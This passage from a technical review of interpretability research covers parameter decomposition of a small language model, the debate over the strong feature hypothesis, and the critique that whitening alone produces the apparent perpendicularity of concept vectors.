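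Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights. The first of these methods appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which points out that singular value decomposition, the standard way of factorising a matrix, cannot separate mechanisms in superposition. Its directions are perpendicular, so it cannot return more parts than the matrix has dimensions. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first method learned parts that add up to the network's weights and kept only the most influential parts active on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a more stable method that needs less compute and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

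Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete, though small, language model. Their method has five steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a small remainder. A part has the form uvᵀ, so it reads the activation along v and writes the result along u. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.
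2. Train a second network to estimate each part's importance at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Scale every part by a number between its importance and 1, run the network and compare its output with the original. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates to reduce this damage.
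5. At the same time, penalise high importance and frequent use, so that each token needs few parts and each part has a narrow job.

Removing parts in arbitrary combinations also reveals when two parts have effects that cancel, like the neurons in the toy networks. A test that only removed all the unimportant parts together would miss such a pair, but this method counts both parts as important.

The language model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Of 38,912 available parts, 9,972 remained in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. The table shows how well the model predicted text without the rest. The last column gives the share of the original training needed to reach the same loss.

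| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts reduced by random permitted amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters more than its size suggests, because most of a model's training goes into the last small improvements. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries scored 10 percent on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the models differ too much for a close comparison. Their method also outperformed transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers, when each was trained in its usual way, but this general advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched.

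The method has a more serious weakness under deliberate attack. When the optimiser took 20 steps to choose the most damaging permitted reductions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83. With 160 steps, it was 25. Parts that the method rates as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in unusual combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such attacks is desirable, but they have no precise standard for how much is enough.

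Nor is the division of the weights always unique. In the example with two neurons, let the second neuron fire when its input exceeds 1.5, and let the red and circle directions be perpendicular. The same weights can come from either of two pairs of parts:

- One part sends red to the first neuron, and the other sends red plus circle to the second.
- One part sends red to both neurons, and the other sends circle to the second.

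Each pair adds up to the same matrix. With either pair, a red circle needs both parts, a red square needs only the first, and a blue circle needs neither. The penalties therefore don't favor either pair, although only the first has a separate part for each neuron's job.

In this account, a causal variable is the signal that passes through a part of the weights, and removing the part sets that signal to zero. The directions along which parts read can still overlap, so parts respond to irrelevant features. The importance estimates are meant to identify which responses matter. The parts and the remainder together reproduce the original weights, so a graph that keeps them all does not need bidirected edges because of overlap alone. Such edges become necessary when a researcher simplifies the graph by removing a part that influenced several others. In a single demonstration, Bushnaq and colleagues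 also tested an edit, using their parts to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions.

### Knowledge without a feature

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether researchers should expect a complete list of features. The essay distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent many features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent nearly all features this way. Its author considers the weak hypothesis well supported, but finding some of these directions is poor evidence for the strong one.

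A network's behavior could also reflect knowledge that the network doesn't represent anywhere. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and applies it to chess. A chess program has to follow the rule for how a knight moves, but it need not contain a "knight's move" feature that it looks up. Many small circuits might produce legal moves instead. A network may also contain variables that don't match any property of the text, such as a count of how often it has repeated an internal step.

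The essay's argument is mostly conceptual. The closest it comes to an experiment is an informal observation from small Pythia models, where autoencoder entries that signalled singular or plural nouns in one circuit seemed to have narrower meanings in the texts that activated them most. The month experiment illustrates the argument more concretely. Llama-3.1-8B answers 82 percent of month questions correctly when the number of months is at most 12, as if it were adding modulo 12, yet it performs badly when asked to do modular arithmetic explicitly. Feucht and colleagues found that the model computes an ordinary sum and later converts it to a month, so a variable for "addition modulo 12" isn't needed to explain the answers.

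A structural causal model can place such knowledge in its rules rather than its variables. For example, the way a knight moves may belong to the rule that turns a board position into a move. Adding a hidden common cause for it would invent a variable that nobody could set. The features that do have directions can still overlap, and the earlier analysis still applies to them. However, the hypothesis of unrepresented knowledge is hard to refute. Failure to find a feature may reflect a poor method, and a sufficiently flexible non-linear alignment map can produce a variable even where the network has none.

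### Patterns that random words share

Some of the evidence for neatly separated features comes from the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words. Park and colleagues had reported that independent concepts have perpendicular vectors, that categories such as kinds of animal form regular shapes, and that a general concept is perpendicular to the difference between a specific concept and the general one. They measured the angles after a whitening step, which transforms each word vector γ into

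g = Σ^(−1/2) γ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. Whitening gives the vectors equal variance in every direction and removes correlations between their coordinates.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with random groups of words and with the random vectors of an untrained model. They found the same patterns in both cases, so the patterns cannot show that training has organised the concepts.

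Whitening makes small overlaps almost inevitable. For centred, whitened vectors, the average squared inner product over all pairs and the average squared length both equal m, the number of dimensions. If the vectors have equal lengths, their average squared cosine is therefore 1/m, whatever they stand for. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees. With equal lengths, the total overlap also equals the lower limit d(d − m)/m given earlier, so whitening has spread the vectors as evenly as the space allows.

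The result for hierarchies follows almost as directly if a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Take any four perpendicular word vectors of length one. Let a be the average of all four and b the average of any two of them. Then a·a and a·b both equal 1/4, so

a·(b − a) = 0

The result is the same whether the four words are animals and the two are mammals, or the four words are unrelated. The regular shapes are no more informative, because three random points almost always form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a new point hardly ever falls inside the shape formed by the others.

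*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the whitened inner product to assess whether concepts are separable and treats values near zero as a sign that they are. But near-zero values are expected by default after whitening, so they do not by themselves show that concepts are causally separable. Whitening also changes only the readouts, not the network, so a later layer that responded to two concepts before will still respond to both.

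The evidence that hierarchies shape the geometry is stronger. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts from word statistics that the directions of greatest variance should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. This pattern appears both in large language models and in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. It does not require exactly perpendicular directions. Since word statistics are enough to predict the pattern, it could arise because the subject of a passage is a hidden common cause of which words appear together. A hidden common cause also helped to arrange the months in a circle in the toy networks. That would explain why the vectors for related animals lie close together without implying that the network ever uses the category "mammal".
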